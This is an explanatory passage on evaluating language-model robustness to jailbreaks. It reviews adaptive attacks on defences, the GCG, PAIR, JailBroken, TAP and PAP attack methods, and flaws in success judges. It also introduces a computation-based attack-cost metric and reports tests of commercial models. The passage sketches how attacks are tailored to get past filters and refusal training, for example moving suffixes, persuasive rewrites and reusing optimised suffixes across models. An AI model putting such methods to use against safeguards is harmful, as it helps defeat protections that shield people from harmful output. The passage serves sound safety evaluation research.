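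According to *Risk Under Pressure*, Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is fixed. The attacks bypassed the defences, typically with success rates above 90%, although the original reports had given attack success rates near zero. The 12 included filters and protective instructions as well as trained models, so the result doesn't measure the success rate against adversarial training specifically. It shows that near-zero attack success in non-adaptive tests is poor evidence of robustness.

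An adaptive attack is designed around how the defence works. If a filter checks each prompt with up to 20 final tokens removed, an evaluator would try a longer suffix or put the adversarial string at the beginning. If a model has learned one fixed refusal, the evaluator could search for prompts that make that refusal unlikely, rather than prompts that make one particular agreeable opening likely. GCG is adaptive in a weaker sense, because it follows the trained model's gradients but keeps its standard target.

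### What else a careful test needs

A test should include at least one kind of attack that was absent from training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, ASD, had its largest advantage over DAT on PAIR, which succeeded against Qwen 3% of the time after ASD and 35% after DAT. But only ASD had trained on PAIR prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that ASD's overall advantage depends on how they implemented PAIR and how long they ran it.

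The developer should also choose the final model using different requests from those in the test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues reported the ASD version of Llama from round seven because it had the lowest Best-of-All rate on the test requests, 8%. The rate was 14% after nine rounds and 16% after ten. Picking the lowest of several fluctuating results makes a method look better than it is.

A test of worst-case robustness needs to sample more than one reply per prompt. After ten rounds, all five attacks together succeeded on 16 of the 100 requests, and sending Llama the unaltered request 1,000 times was enough for 15 of those. A test that took only the model's most likely reply to each request could have missed most of these failures.

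The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded should itself be checked against human judgments. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first used a judge that searched responses for refusal phrases. It counted 16.8% of attacks on Llama 3 8B and 40.8% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B as successful. With a language model as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list included "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and at least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 responses counted as successful attacks were refusals with a curly one. Removing those 49 lowers the model's rate to about 21%.

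The second judge has problems too. It labelled 29.1% of all replies as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as fully harmful, so the definition of success changes the result elevenfold. Niloy and Rahaman haven't validated either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

Small details of the prompt can also change the result. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues put a space between the request and GCG's suffix, the attack's success rate on the original Qwen fell from 91% to 83%. The evaluator should therefore send exactly the text that the attack optimised, inside the deployed model's chat template.

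Helpfulness tests have to use the same model and settings as the robustness tests. Otherwise a developer can report robustness from a version that refuses most requests and helpfulness from one that refuses fewer.

### Counting the attacker's computation

Suppose one model gives harmful instructions on the first attempt and another on the tenth. Both have an ASR of 100% with a budget of ten attempts, although the second took more work to break. Cryptographers and other security researchers call the work needed to break a system its *work factor*. *Risk Under Pressure* applies the idea to chat models by counting arithmetic operations instead of attempts.

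Let R(k) be the share of requests that an attack breaks within k steps, and C(k) the average computation it uses per request, stopping early when it succeeds. Plotting R against C gives a *risk-compute curve*. The main summary is the computation at which half the requests are broken:

$$C_{50}=\min_k\{\,C(k): R(k)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

The operation count covers the target model, the judge, the gradients and any model that writes the attacks. The table gives C₅₀ in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. The JailBroken attack tries ready-made templates, such as role play or an encoded version of the request.

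| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest multiplied the computation needed for GCG by 20, but for JailBroken by only 2.8. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so attacking the largest model takes at most 22.8 units here, however much GCG needs. Best-of-All ASR applies the same logic to attack success rates.

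The two Qwen3 models show why testing with one attack isn't enough. SafeRL is the version trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. It resisted PAIR better than the standard model did, so an evaluator who used only PAIR would have reported an improvement, but GCG broke SafeRL almost twice as often as it broke the standard model.

"Not reached" again means that the search failed. GCG ran for only ten steps, compared with 250 in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests, and already succeeded on 36% of requests to the standard Qwen3 model. A longer run might well have passed 50%. The paper lists its lack of adaptive attacks as a limitation.

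C₅₀ is also an average over many requests, so it can hide weaknesses on the particular request an attacker may care about. For SafeRL under JailBroken, C₅₀ differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment. An attacker can also develop a prompt on one model and reuse it on another. Suffixes that GCG had optimised on a different open model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, without any search on that model.

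The absolute numbers should be treated with caution. By the paper's own formula, one pass of its 8-billion-parameter judge over about 2,000 tokens takes some 32 trillion operations, more than the 8.2 trillion in the table for breaking the smallest model with JailBroken. The published totals therefore seem to leave out the judge or count it differently. Adding the same judging computation to every step would narrow the relative gaps between the attacks that need little computation, so anyone reporting attack computation has to say what the total includes.

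### An outside test of commercial models

Outsiders can't compute gradients on most commercial models, but they can send prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 this way, with 7,826 harmful requests. He used attack software made by the AI security laboratory he heads at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

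Franco ran two attacks at full scale on all three models. TAP is a tree-search variant of PAIR, while PAP rewrites the request once with a persuasive justification and gets no feedback. Five judge models from different companies then checked each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four confirmed it. The table gives percentages, and its third row follows from the first two.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
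|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAP | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Broken by at least one of the two | 8.5–11.5 | 5.0–5.4 | 8.8–16.4 |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Franco's headline result is the average rate over both attacks, which is 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. This average understates the worst case, because the rate for TAP alone is higher for every model.

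Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from not replying. When it did reply, TAP succeeded almost as often as on Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the models differed even among attempts that got a reply, and the newest model did worst.

Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, which weakens the comparison between the two. He argues that a stronger attacker can't explain the whole difference, partly because the gap under TAP vanishes among attempts that got a reply. But his table shows 9.7% and 12.1% for those attempts, so the gap only shrinks. Rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the question, but he hasn't done so.

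The rates also depend on how many of the five judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If one vote is enough, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed 10.4% of the time, the highest rate of the three models. If all five must agree, the rate for Opus 4.8 falls to 1.4%, and Fable 5.1 has the highest rate at 4.1%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. The panel saw only replies that an earlier automatic judge had flagged, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand.

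Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it trained these models against jailbreaks, so the results can't be credited to min-max training alone. Other safety training may have contributed, and an empty reply could come from a separate filter. The tests also can't show how well the models would resist an attacker with access to their parameters.

### Is the field making progress?

A sceptic can argue from this record that adversarial machine learning for language models is making no progress. Developers report a low attack success rate for a new defence, then someone designs an attack for that defence and the rate goes back up. The problem is also less well defined than it was for images, so researchers can't easily agree whether newer defences are better than older ones.

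Adversarial training can improve a model's robustness even when a claim of near-perfect robustness turns out to be false. The stronger version of PAIR ended DAT's perfect score, but it succeeded on only 35% of requests with the DAT version of Qwen, compared with 92% with the original. PAIR wasn't designed against DAT, though, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attack designed for that purpose could succeed much more often.

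Some old attacks seem to have stopped working on the newest commercial models. Franco tried encodings, ciphers and fixed role-play templates about 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. In Niloy and Rahaman's test of seven small open models, disguised requests drew fully harmful replies 7.1% of the time. The prompts and judges differ too much for a direct comparison, but these attacks clearly rarely work on the commercial models. A sceptic can answer that attackers will use persuasion instead, which takes no more effort and worked on Fable 5.1.

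The dispute is partly about what counts as progress. None of these tests has shown that a chat model can withstand a well-informed attacker with large resources. Progress could also mean that the minimum effort needed for a successful attack has increased. That claim is testable, but the existing studies don't test it properly. Evaluators would have to run the same adaptive attackers, with the same computation and judge, against successive defences at equal levels of helpfulness.
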